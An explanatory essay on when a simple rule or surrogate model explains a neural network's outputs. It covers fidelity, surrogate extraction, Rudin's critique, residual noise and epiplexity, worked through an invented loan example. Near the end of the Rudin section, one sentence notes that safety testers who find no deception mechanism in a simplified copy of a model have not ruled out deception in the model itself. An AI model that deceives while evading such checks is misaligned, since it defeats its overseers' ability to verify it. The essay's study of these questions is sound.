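# When does a simple rule fully explain a neural network's behaviour?

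## What does it mean to explain a network's behaviour by a rule?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may encode a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and the output a diagnosis, a next word or a decision. The network computes the output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients (its weights), adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result (its activation) to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

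Nobody writes down in advance the procedure a neural network follows, and large networks have billions of weights. People who rely on a network therefore look for a rule, a shorter description of how outputs depend on inputs that a person can state and apply without running the network. Occasionally a simple rule predicts nearly everything a network does, and what remains looks like noise. Whether such a rule explains the network's behaviour depends on what an explanation has to achieve. Philosophers disagree about this, as do machine-learning researchers.

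In an invented example, a bank's network decides 1,000 loan applications and approves 500. An analyst who has only the applications and the decisions proposes the rule "approve if income exceeds debts". The rule matches the network's decision in 950 cases. In 30 of the 50 disagreements, the applicant is self-employed and has an income that exceeds their debts, so the rule would approve the loan, but the network refuses it. The analyst has noticed no pattern in the other 20 disagreements.

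A rule's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs, and here it is 95%. The residual is the part of the network's outputs that the rule does not predict, which here is the 50 decisions. The analyst presumably wants the rule to hold for more than these 1,000 files, perhaps for all the applications the bank receives in a year. The input distribution is this wider range of inputs, together with how often each kind occurs.

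### Noise in a deterministic system

Calling the 20 odd cases, or all 50, noise could be misleading, because the network's decisions on them are repeatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as deterministic functions, meaning that the same input always gives the same output and a researcher can repeat any experiment exactly. This is a slight idealisation, since rounding in parallel hardware can vary slightly between runs. If the bank runs the 50 files through the network again, the network will refuse the same people.

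A language model can give different answers to the same question, even though it computes the same probabilities each time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deal with this by separating the model from the software around it. For a given input, the model assigns a fixed probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then picks a token, often at random. An explanation of the model has to account for the probabilities but not for the random choice.

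The 50 residual decisions in the loan example are an "error term" of the kind found in the causal models that social scientists build of, say, juvenile delinquency. The equations in those models are deterministic, and the error term stands in for everything they omit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* contrasts such models with radioactive decay, which physicists usually take to be irreducibly indeterministic. The 50 decisions are noise only in the sense that the analyst can't predict them with these methods and this vocabulary. A colleague who thinks to ask about employment status will see a pattern in 30 of them.

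### What the rule is about

The bank cares about whether loans are repaid, while the analyst's rule describes the network. These are easy to confuse because people often judge a network and a description of it by the same kind of percentage. Craven and Shavlik (1995) distinguished them in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained network and builds a decision tree, a flowchart of tests, that approximates the network. They measured the trees' fidelity to the network separately from their accuracy.

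A rule can be faithful to a network but inaccurate about the world, or the reverse. A rule with perfect fidelity would reproduce every bad loan decision the network makes. Other researchers use a network only as a means of finding good rules about the world. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* reports that several of them found that the extracted rules did better on unseen cases than the original networks. Each case that such a rule gets right and the network gets wrong makes the rule a less accurate description of the network.

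Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In testing, it agreed with expert assessment on 77% of images when there were four categories, and on 87% when there were only two, dense and non-dense. These figures measure how often the network agreed with radiologists, not how well anyone could describe the network. According to Erasmus and colleagues, the weights and the image explain why the network put a given image in a given class, while the training procedure and the training data explain why its classifications tend to be accurate.

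It seems wrong to treat an explanation of the process that generated the data as the ground truth for an explanation of the model. The loan network, for example, may have learned something false about self-employed people, and an analyst who corrected the falsehood would no longer be describing the network. Some researchers do accept this ground truth, but *Statistics and explainability* (2024) stops short of endorsing it. Measuring how far an explanation of a model departs from the truth about the data requires knowing that truth independently. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) therefore simulates 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from known equations, trains a model on each dataset, and explains that model.

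Another confusion is about how many outputs the rule covers. A refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision, while a regulator wants one that covers them all. Erasmus and colleagues call an explanation local relative to another if it covers only a subset of the outputs the other covers. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, so that −3 and 3 both give 3. The rule "the output equals the input" holds for every positive input but fails for every negative one. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP produce local explanations by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near a single input. "Refused because self-employed" may well be correct for one applicant, in the sense that changing this one entry would reverse the decision, but it can't explain why the network also refused an employed applicant. Collecting such explanations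 for a thousand applicants would still not produce a rule for the network's decisions.

The last distinction is between what a network computes and how it computes it. Suppose one loan network subtracts debts from income and approves if the result is above 0, while another divides income by debts and approves if the result is above 1. For an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 25,000, the first network computes 15,000 and the second computes 1.6, so both approve the loan. As long as everyone has some debts, the two networks agree on every possible applicant, so nobody could tell them apart from their decisions alone. An engineer could tell them apart by adding 1 to the intermediate result in each network. This would hardly ever change the first network's decisions, but it would make the second approve everyone with any income.

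"Approve if income exceeds debts" is thus a complete behavioural explanation of both networks, meaning that it gives the relation between their inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation would also have to give the steps in between, and would differ between the two networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction. Their "behavioural faithfulness" requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model. Their "explanatory faithfulness" requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations, layer by layer, on the inputs in question. (Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simpler algorithm and a network respond alike to interventions, gives a precise version of a related requirement.) They place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, the middle of the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to analyse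 any information-processing machine. The other two are the goal of the computation and its physical implementation.

A version of this gap also appears in statistics. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) notes that with a limited amount of real data, the best model for prediction may differ from the one obtained by estimating the "true model", though the difference may vanish if the data are unlimited or free of noise. A network comes close to meeting both conditions, because we can query it as often as we like and the same input always gives the same output. A rule that predicts well on every input is therefore a true description of the network's function from inputs to outputs. It may still be wrong about the steps inside the network, as the subtracting and dividing networks show.

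Research on those steps is called mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say it aims to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its guiding belief is that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. This is so far an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar conjecture, that people can understand everything important in such a system's behaviour, and say they offer no argument for it.

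### The form of the claim

A person who proposes a rule as an explanation is claiming something of this form: on this input distribution, the outputs equal rule R plus a residual. In symbols, for inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

f(x) = R(x) + e(x),

where f is the network and e the residual. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, then e is 0 for the 950 applicants on whom rule and network agree, −1 for the 30 self-employed applicants, and either 1 or −1 for the remaining 20.

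The equation holds for any rule, because e is defined as the difference between f and R. Even "approve everyone" satisfies it, with a residual of −1 for each of the 500 applicants the network refuses. The claim is informative only if its proponent adds something about R or e, for instance that R is short, or that e is small or has no pattern. Even then, three things remain to be settled.

A rule's fidelity depends partly on the choice of inputs. If the bank opens a branch in a town full of freelancers, fidelity will probably fall, even though neither the rule nor the network has changed. A fidelity percentage therefore means very little unless the distribution of inputs is also given.

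Then there is the measure of error. Counting disagreements suits yes-or-no decisions. For numerical outputs, Erasmus and colleagues give the example of the squared deviation between the network f(x) and a simpler function g(x), summed over all inputs:

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx.

Whether a rule explains a network can depend on which output the rule has to predict. Suppose a bank's network gives each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores above 0.5. Applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same decision, so a rule that predicts every decision might still predict the scores badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim, "Dmitry's Koan", which says that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose a metric for precision. They think the choice depends on the interpreter's purposes. For example, guarantees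 about a safety-critical system require a finer scale than rough monitoring does.

The remaining choice is the language in which R may be written. If the analyst may use only the words "income" and "debts", no rule can pick out the 30 self-employed applicants by their self-employment. If any computer program is allowed, R can be a copy of the network and the residual is zero, but then applying R in effect means running the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out more generally that every explanation depends on the concepts its audience starts with.

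### Laws, mechanisms and compression

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what turns a true description into an explanation. In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model, published in 1948, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true, include a law of nature that the argument needs, and logically entail the event. For the loan network, the law would be "approve if income exceeds debts" and the particular facts would be an applicant's finances. The rule does not strictly qualify, because a law with 50 exceptions is false. Hempel's statistical variant requires only that the premises make the outcome highly probable. It could accommodate the 950 decisions that follow the rule, but it cannot explain an outcome that the premises made improbable.

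Erasmus and colleagues meet the strict standard for the mammogram classifier, an 18-layer network. They list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the law that the system assigns an image to its most probable class. The classification follows from these premises. They conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand but never less explainable. Some philosophers would not count such a list as an explanation, because they hold that an explanation has to produce understanding in its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding varies from person to person, while the relation between premises and conclusion does not. Whether or not the list counts as an explanation, a complete account is easy to produce by printing the weights, but it is hard to find one that is also simple.

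A valid deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, no man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones takes them, and so John Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant. Rules for networks can fail in the same way. Suppose the applicants whose income exceeds their debts, and no others, had ticked some box on the form. The rule "approve if the box is ticked" would then match the same 950 decisions, even if the network gave the box no weight.

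Salmon's first, statistical remedy was to divide the cases into classes within which no further attribute changes the probability of the outcome. "Income exceeds debts" is not such a class if, as the 30 cases suggest, the network refuses self-employed applicants in it more often than others. Whenever a deterministic network approves some members of a class and refuses others, some attribute separates the two groups, even if it is only being on the list of refusals. So unless something limits which attributes count, the dividing can stop only when every class has an approval rate of 0 or 1.

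Salmon later came to think that statistics could not capture causes, and required an explanation to trace the causal processes and interactions that lead to an event. Recent mechanists similarly require it to describe, without gaps, the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon. Mechanistic interpretability comes from this tradition, in which a very detailed account can still omit something relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas of some 6 × 10²³ molecules that expands and settles at a new pressure. A record of every molecule's path would not show that a great many other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, a printout of all the activations for one loan applicant does not show that a slightly higher income would have made no difference, whereas a rule does.

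A third tradition ties understanding to compression. Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that a person understands something better the more useful information they can generate from a smaller, accurate representation of it. For example, a person can remember a long string of alternating 0s and 1s just by knowing that it alternates and starts with 0. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. He would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas a logician could rebuild the proof from a few ideas. To measure compression, Wilkenfeld uses the principle of minimum description length, which adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data described with its help. By this measure, the analyst's rule plus a list of 50 exceptions is much shorter than a list of 1,000 decisions.

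A compressed description need not be easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, and Wilkenfeld restricts his account to compressions that a person can use. A short description can also miss the cause. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* describes a fair coin that happens to come up 0 in all 100,000 tosses. A method that inferred a fair coin from this data would be a bad method, even though its answer would be true. With a network, we can inspect the weights as well as the decisions, and may find that the shortest rule for its 1,000 decisions is not the one the weights compute.

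## How well must a rule predict the network's outputs?

The most common test of a rule is how well it predicts the network's outputs. The test is convenient because an analyst can run the network without looking inside it. A complete explanation must pass this test, but several rules that contradict each other can also pass if they make the same predictions on every test input.

### Fitting a surrogate model

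Researchers usually get such rules by training a surrogate, a simpler model fitted in the ordinary way except that it learns from the network's outputs instead of the true labels. For the loan network, an analyst would run a set of applications through the network, record its decisions and fit something readable to them, such as a decision tree, a list of if–then rules or a linear formula. They would then count how often the surrogate and the network agree on fresh applications. The applications have to be fresh because a large enough tree could memorise the first set. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example in which five lines of Python train a network, record its predicted classes and fit a tree at most three tests deep.

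TREPAN, the 1995 algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, also invents inputs of its own. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data as it goes deeper, because every test divides the examples among more branches. TREPAN generates extra examples that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and runs the network on them, so that it can consider at least 1,000 examples before it chooses each test. It draws each feature's value separately, which means that some invented cases may combine values that never occur together in reality. To choose where to grow the tree next, it gives each node n the score

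f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and gets 90% of them right scores 0.04. It takes precedence over a node that receives 5% and gets half of them right, which scores 0.025.

On four datasets, trees with an average of 9 to 12 tests agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. There the tree matched the true labels on 87.6% of cases, slightly more often than it matched the network it was supposed to imitate.

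In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a soft decision tree to classify handwritten digits. Each inner node multiplies the image's pixels by learned weights, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability of branching right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. A tree of depth 8 trained only on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. A tree of the same depth trained on a blend of the true labels and a neural network's predictions reached 96.76%, while the network reached 99.21%.

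These figures are accuracies, but they also put limits on the fidelity. The network was right on 2.45% more of the images than the tree, so the two disagreed on at least that many. They can only disagree when at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most 0.79% + 3.24% = 4.03% of images. The tree's fidelity was therefore between about 96.0% and 97.5%. Fidelity was lower for Frosst and Hinton's tree for recognising capital letters from numerical measurements. That tree reached 81.0% accuracy, against 95.9% for the group of networks it was trained to imitate, so its fidelity was at most 85.1%.

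*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local method that makes many altered copies of a single input, runs the network on them and fits a surrogate, usually a linear one, giving closer copies more weight. The copies are drawn at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. The surrogate may also fit poorly even in a small neighbourhood. In the tests in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as the network gained layers. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees also fell, but trees with small neural networks built into them held up well.

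Recent methods that describe a whole network can match nearly all its outputs with few rules, though not on every dataset. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a simple kind of graph network, which classifies items partly by the items linked to them. On PubMed, a collection of medical papers linked by citations, 31 rules matched the network on 99.9% of test papers. A rival method, LogicXGNN, matched it on 69.7% with 153 rules. On Cora, another citation dataset, the newer method produced more rules, 77, but matched only 90.7% of outputs, presumably because the network's behaviour there is harder to put into rules of this form.

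Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, bred sets of rules with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. The algorithm scored candidates on their agreement with a network and, in some runs, on having few conditions. Rewarding brevity reduced the average number of conditions in the rule sets for three medical datasets from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14. The paper reports how often the rules matched the true diagnoses, not how often they matched the network. In one set of breast-cancer cases, the network made no test errors, so the two figures are the same, and rule sets with an average of 1.5 conditions agreed with the network 94.7% of the time.

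### Agreement, variance and divergence

A rule can have a high agreement rate because the network gives the same output for most inputs. Suppose the bank's network had approved 950 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 500. The rule "always approve" would then have a fidelity of 95%, the same as the analyst's rule about income and debts, even though it ignores the applicants' details and gets every refusal wrong.

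One remedy is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if rule and network made their decisions independently, each at its own approval rate. For "always approve", both are 0.95 and kappa is 0. In the original example, where the network approves half the applicants, chance agreement is 0.5, and the analyst's rule gets a kappa of (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9. Reporting fidelity separately for approvals and refusals would expose the trap just as well.

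When the output is a number, such as a price, the usual measure is the share of variance explained, or R². Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, applies it to linear surrogates of networks:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where f is the network, g the surrogate and E the average over inputs. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores 0, so the measure already corrects for the trap that "always approve" exploits. Some researchers prefer the root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as the output. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, computes it over 50,000 artificial inputs around the point in question.

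Many networks output probabilities, and then the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a natural measure. If the network gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and the rule gives it qᵢ, the divergence on that input is

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprise for someone who relies on the rule's probabilities when outcomes follow the network's. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the network gives an approval a probability of 0.99. A rule that gives it 0.95 has a divergence of about 0.04 bits, and a rule that gives it 0.51 has a divergence of about 0.89 bits, though both predict approval. The divergence is infinite if the rule gives zero probability to an outcome that has a nonzero probability under the network. A rule that gives its predictions a probability of 1 therefore needs some allowance for error before anyone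 can score it this way.

No measure has a natural pass mark. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, sets four requirements for a faithful surrogate. Its graded outputs must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's, and kappa must be at least 0.8. The surrogate must also still match the model after researchers disable the parts of the model that the surrogate does not mention, which tests whether it reflects the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. The numerical thresholds are conventions, and the study also reports how many surrogates pass when the correlation and accuracy thresholds change.

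### New kinds of input

A surrogate's fidelity can fall sharply or hardly at all when the inputs change. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs both in those districts and in the richest tenth, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving less linearly in the poorest districts, though a narrower spread of predicted prices would also lower the share of variance explained.

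The breast-cancer rules of Kodavanti and colleagues show a similar drop. The rules' fidelity was 94.7% on cases without extreme measurements, which made up the middle 80% of the data. On the remaining cases, the rules were much more accurate than the network (92.5% against 75.9%), so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of them, and fidelity was at most 83.4%.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of correctly nested brackets such as "([]){}". The strings had 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict which bracket closes next, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with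 a list for each earlier position (the key) and draws information from the positions that match best.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys in the network's second layer, which had 32 numbers each, by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in the training strings. They left the rest of the network unchanged and didn't retrain it, so the result isn't a surrogate in the sense above. With only four directions left, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings whose patterns of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could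 still handle.

The errors arose because the simplified queries and keys captured a bracket's depth only roughly, though they still captured whether it was odd or even. This may have been enough for the easier, familiar strings, but an analyst who studied the simplified network would have missed the finer information that let the original network handle new ones.

A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a single earlier position, the simplified network matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

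They also found a gap in a more realistic task. They trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java programs and simplified one attention head (a unit that performs one such comparison) at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. Agreement fell most when they simplified a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. They found no discernible gap on Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. A test that put a familiar verb into new combinations also showed no discernible gap. The networks were all small, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

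A simpler experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reproduces the effect. The researchers trained a network to identify one easy feature of its inputs and one hard one. When they kept only the two strongest directions in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. The two-direction version would therefore get a perfect score on a test that covered only the easy feature.

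Later work shows that data like the training data may not reveal which rule a network follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules "valid if the numbers are equal" and "valid if the brackets nest" therefore both fit the data perfectly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind, so both rules matched at least 99% of every network's outputs on those strings.

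The two rules give opposite answers for a string such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but does not nest. On 1,000 such strings, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third, smaller group classified a string as valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule has a fidelity of only about 75% on the familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Choosing rules by their fidelity on familiar data would therefore have excluded the rule that predicted this group's outputs on the new strings.

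Li and colleagues found that networks whose attention tracked the nesting in familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. An analyst who can't look inside a network needs test inputs on which the candidate rules differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI research should study training, recommends inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. An analyst who suspects that the loan network's true rule uses total income rather than salary should test applicants who live off investments, because ten of them would be more informative than another thousand ordinary applications.

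### Rudin's dilemma

Some critics think that even a good surrogate should not count as an explanation. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it, and that any other surrogate misdescribes the network in some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, its account is wrong the other 10% of the time, and a person who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it in any of them.

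Rudin would rather build models that people can read in the first place, and she denies that this usually makes them less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She says a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate.

The first half of the dilemma is an argument against keeping the network, not against the surrogate as an explanation. Frosst and Hinton intended their tree to replace the network, even though it was somewhat less accurate. If 31 rules reproduced a network's every output, they would show that the network computes something fairly simple, and Rudin accepts that the original model would then be interpretable. But Rudin's claim that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model" holds only if faithfulness covers the computation as well as the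 outputs. The subtracting and dividing loan networks, for example, could share a perfect surrogate even though they compute their outputs differently.

The second half depends on what people know about the errors. Suppose that 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are self-employed with incomes above their debts, and that the network refuses 30 of them. The analyst can withdraw the rule for all 100 and tell those applicants that it does not cover them. For the other 900, the rule is right 880 times, a fidelity of 97.8%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the share of cases that a surrogate fits acceptably and warning about the regions where it is unreliable. TREPAN already computes most of what such a report needs, because it estimates the tree's fidelity at each node to decide where to grow the tree.

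With a map of this sort, an imperfect surrogate can still be useful. A regulator who wants to know the bank's general policy would learn a great deal from a rule that covers 90% of applicants, with its exceptions marked. Rudin's worry applies more strongly to a defendant who wants to know the reason for one decision, because his case could be one of the 20 errors that remain unexplained. The map also depends on the inputs used to make it. A map of Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks made only from familiar strings would have shown almost no errors.

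Rudin also objects that a surrogate may agree with a network while using different features, which a map of the surrogate's errors would not reveal. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and the tool seems to combine its inputs non-linearly, which ProPublica's model could not capture. She suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions". Likewise, in safety testing, researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a simplified copy of a model have not shown that the model itself has none, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

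High fidelity establishes a limit on how often the rule fails. Suppose a rule agrees with the bank's network on all of 1,000 fresh applications, chosen at random. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.3%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so the analyst can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The limit applies only to applications of the same kind, and if the bank receives 100,000 a year, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean nearly 300 exceptions.

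Exceptions to a rule can be important even when they are rare. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the real costs, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear regression. A linear surrogate of the network explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variance in the real costs, less than the ordinary regression did. Eshbaugh concludes that the network outperformed a linear formula because of the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

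## When can the unexplained remainder be treated as noise?

A small residual is not always noise, as Eshbaugh's insurance network shows. To call a residual noise is to claim that nobody using a stated class of methods can find a further pattern in it. Support for that claim depends on how thoroughly the analyst has looked, and there are four standard places to look.

### Testing the 50 loan disagreements

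The most direct test is to try to predict the residual from the input. The analyst trains a second model to predict from an application whether the rule and the network will disagree, then checks on new applications whether it does better than making the same prediction for every applicant. The check has to score the predicted probabilities, because counting right and wrong answers can miss what the second model has learned. For example, the rule fails for 30% of the self-employed applicants with incomes above their debts and for 2.2% of the others. Agreement is more likely in both groups, so a model that had learned both percentages would still predict agreement for everybody. It would be right 95% of the time, the same as a model that had learned nothing about how the groups differ.

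Another test is whether the disagreements cluster. The self-employed group contains 10% of the applicants but 30 of the 50 disagreements. If the disagreements were scattered at random, about 5 would fall in that group, and the chance of 30 or more would be below one in a trillion.

A search for clusters can also find patterns that are only coincidences. Suppose the analyst checks the other 20 disagreements against 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the applicants. By chance, about 40 of these attributes will be true of at least 15 of the 20 cases or false of at least 15. The analyst can guard against this by testing each candidate pattern on new applications. This is easier with a network than with people, because the analyst can write as many applications as necessary.

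The analyst can also change details of a disputed application that shouldn't matter, such as the date, and rerun it to see whether the disagreement recurs. If each disagreement were like an independent toss of a biased coin, it would recur in about 5% of the altered copies. If the 30 refusals recur in nearly every copy but disappear when the analyst changes "self-employed" to "employed", they have a common cause. Tiny changes are poor evidence because a network's output often varies smoothly with its input, so a disagreement may survive them whatever its cause.

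The last test is whether the residual grows when the mix of inputs changes. If half the applicants at the new branch in the freelancers' town are self-employed with incomes above their debts, and the network treats each group as before, the rule will fail on about 16% of applications instead of 5%.

The 30 refusals fail all four tests. The analyst has noticed no pattern in the other 20 disagreements, so they can be treated as noise for now, though a better method might reveal one.

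### Noise relative to an observer

Statistics has a stricter standard, called sufficiency. A rule's output is sufficient if, once we know it, the input tells us nothing more about the network's output. In symbols, for every input x and every possible output y,

P(f(x) = y | R(x), x) = P(f(x) = y | R(x)).

The analyst's rule fails this condition. Among applicants the rule would approve, the probability of refusal is higher, at 30%, for those who are self-employed.

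A rule is sufficient for a deterministic network only if its verdict alone determines the network's output. As with Salmon's classes, the probability of each output given the verdict must be 0 or 1. (A rule that was always wrong about a yes-or-no decision would also qualify, because one could reverse its verdict.) Adding a perfect clause about the self-employed would not make the analyst's rule sufficient, because 20 disagreements would remain. A useful definition of noise therefore has to limit what the observer can do with the input.

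Mathematicians had a similar difficulty in defining a random sequence, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. An early idea was that a random sequence is one that passes every statistical test. No sequence does, because for every sequence there is a test that checks only whether the data differ from that sequence, and the sequence itself fails it. In the same way, a list of the 50 disputed applicants would "predict" the residual. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by admitting only tests that a computer program could carry out. Cryptographers are stricter and admit only tests that run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

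A completely determined sequence can be random by the cryptographers' standard. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a programming library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key. Anyone with the key can compute every number in advance, but nobody without it should be able to tell a good cipher's output from coin tosses in any feasible time. Suppose the loan network encrypted each application number this way and reversed its decision whenever the result fell in the lowest 2%. Those reversals would be noise to the analyst, but an engineer with the key could predict all of them with a short program.

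"Epiplexity" is Finzi and colleagues' name for the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can extract. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They select the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average surprise that remains for someone who relies on the program's probabilities. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the surprise that remains under P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise for that observer. A conditional version gives the program an input and asks only for the probabilities of the output, which fits the case of a network.

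With this definition, the boundary between structure and noise depends on the observer's time limit. An observer finds no noise if it has time to run a copy of the loan network and enough decisions to predict to make such a long program worthwhile. An observer with less time must use a quicker rule, and whatever that rule misses counts as entropy. For example, Finzi and colleagues prove that when a pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n bits, the output has almost n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time observer. An observer with no time limit would find only k bits of entropy.

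Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. In the simpler of their two methods, they plot the network's error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The same method could be used to test a residual for structure. If the second model's error on fresh cases never falls below that of a constant guess, an observer with that model and that much computing power has found no structure, though training a larger model might still reveal some.

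### The noise ceiling

Theories of human behaviour face noise of a more stubborn kind, because people in the same situation choose differently, and so does the same person on different days. Even the best possible theory makes some errors. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan therefore measure a theory's completeness as its improvement over a simple baseline, divided by the largest improvement that anyone could achieve with the same inputs:

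completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The noise ceiling is the performance of the best possible predictor. If that predictor errs 20% of the time, a baseline 40%, and a theory 25%, the theory is 75% complete, because it removes 15 of the 20 percentage points of the baseline's error that any predictor could remove.

The lowest achievable error in predicting a deterministic network is zero. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that someone who infers a model from noisy data has to weigh simplicity against fit, because a perfect fit would include the noise. An interpreter, they note, has the network itself and faces no such noise. They therefore let the user set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it.

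The loan rule is 90% complete by Fudenberg and colleagues' formula. A baseline that approves everyone is wrong in 50% of cases, the rule in 5%, and the best predictor in none, so the rule removes 45 of the 50 percentage points of error that the best predictor removes. If the analyst treated the errors in the 20 patternless cases as unavoidable, the lowest achievable error would rise to 2% and completeness to 94%. Treating all 50 errors as unavoidable would raise completeness to 100%, but the rule would still explain the same decisions.

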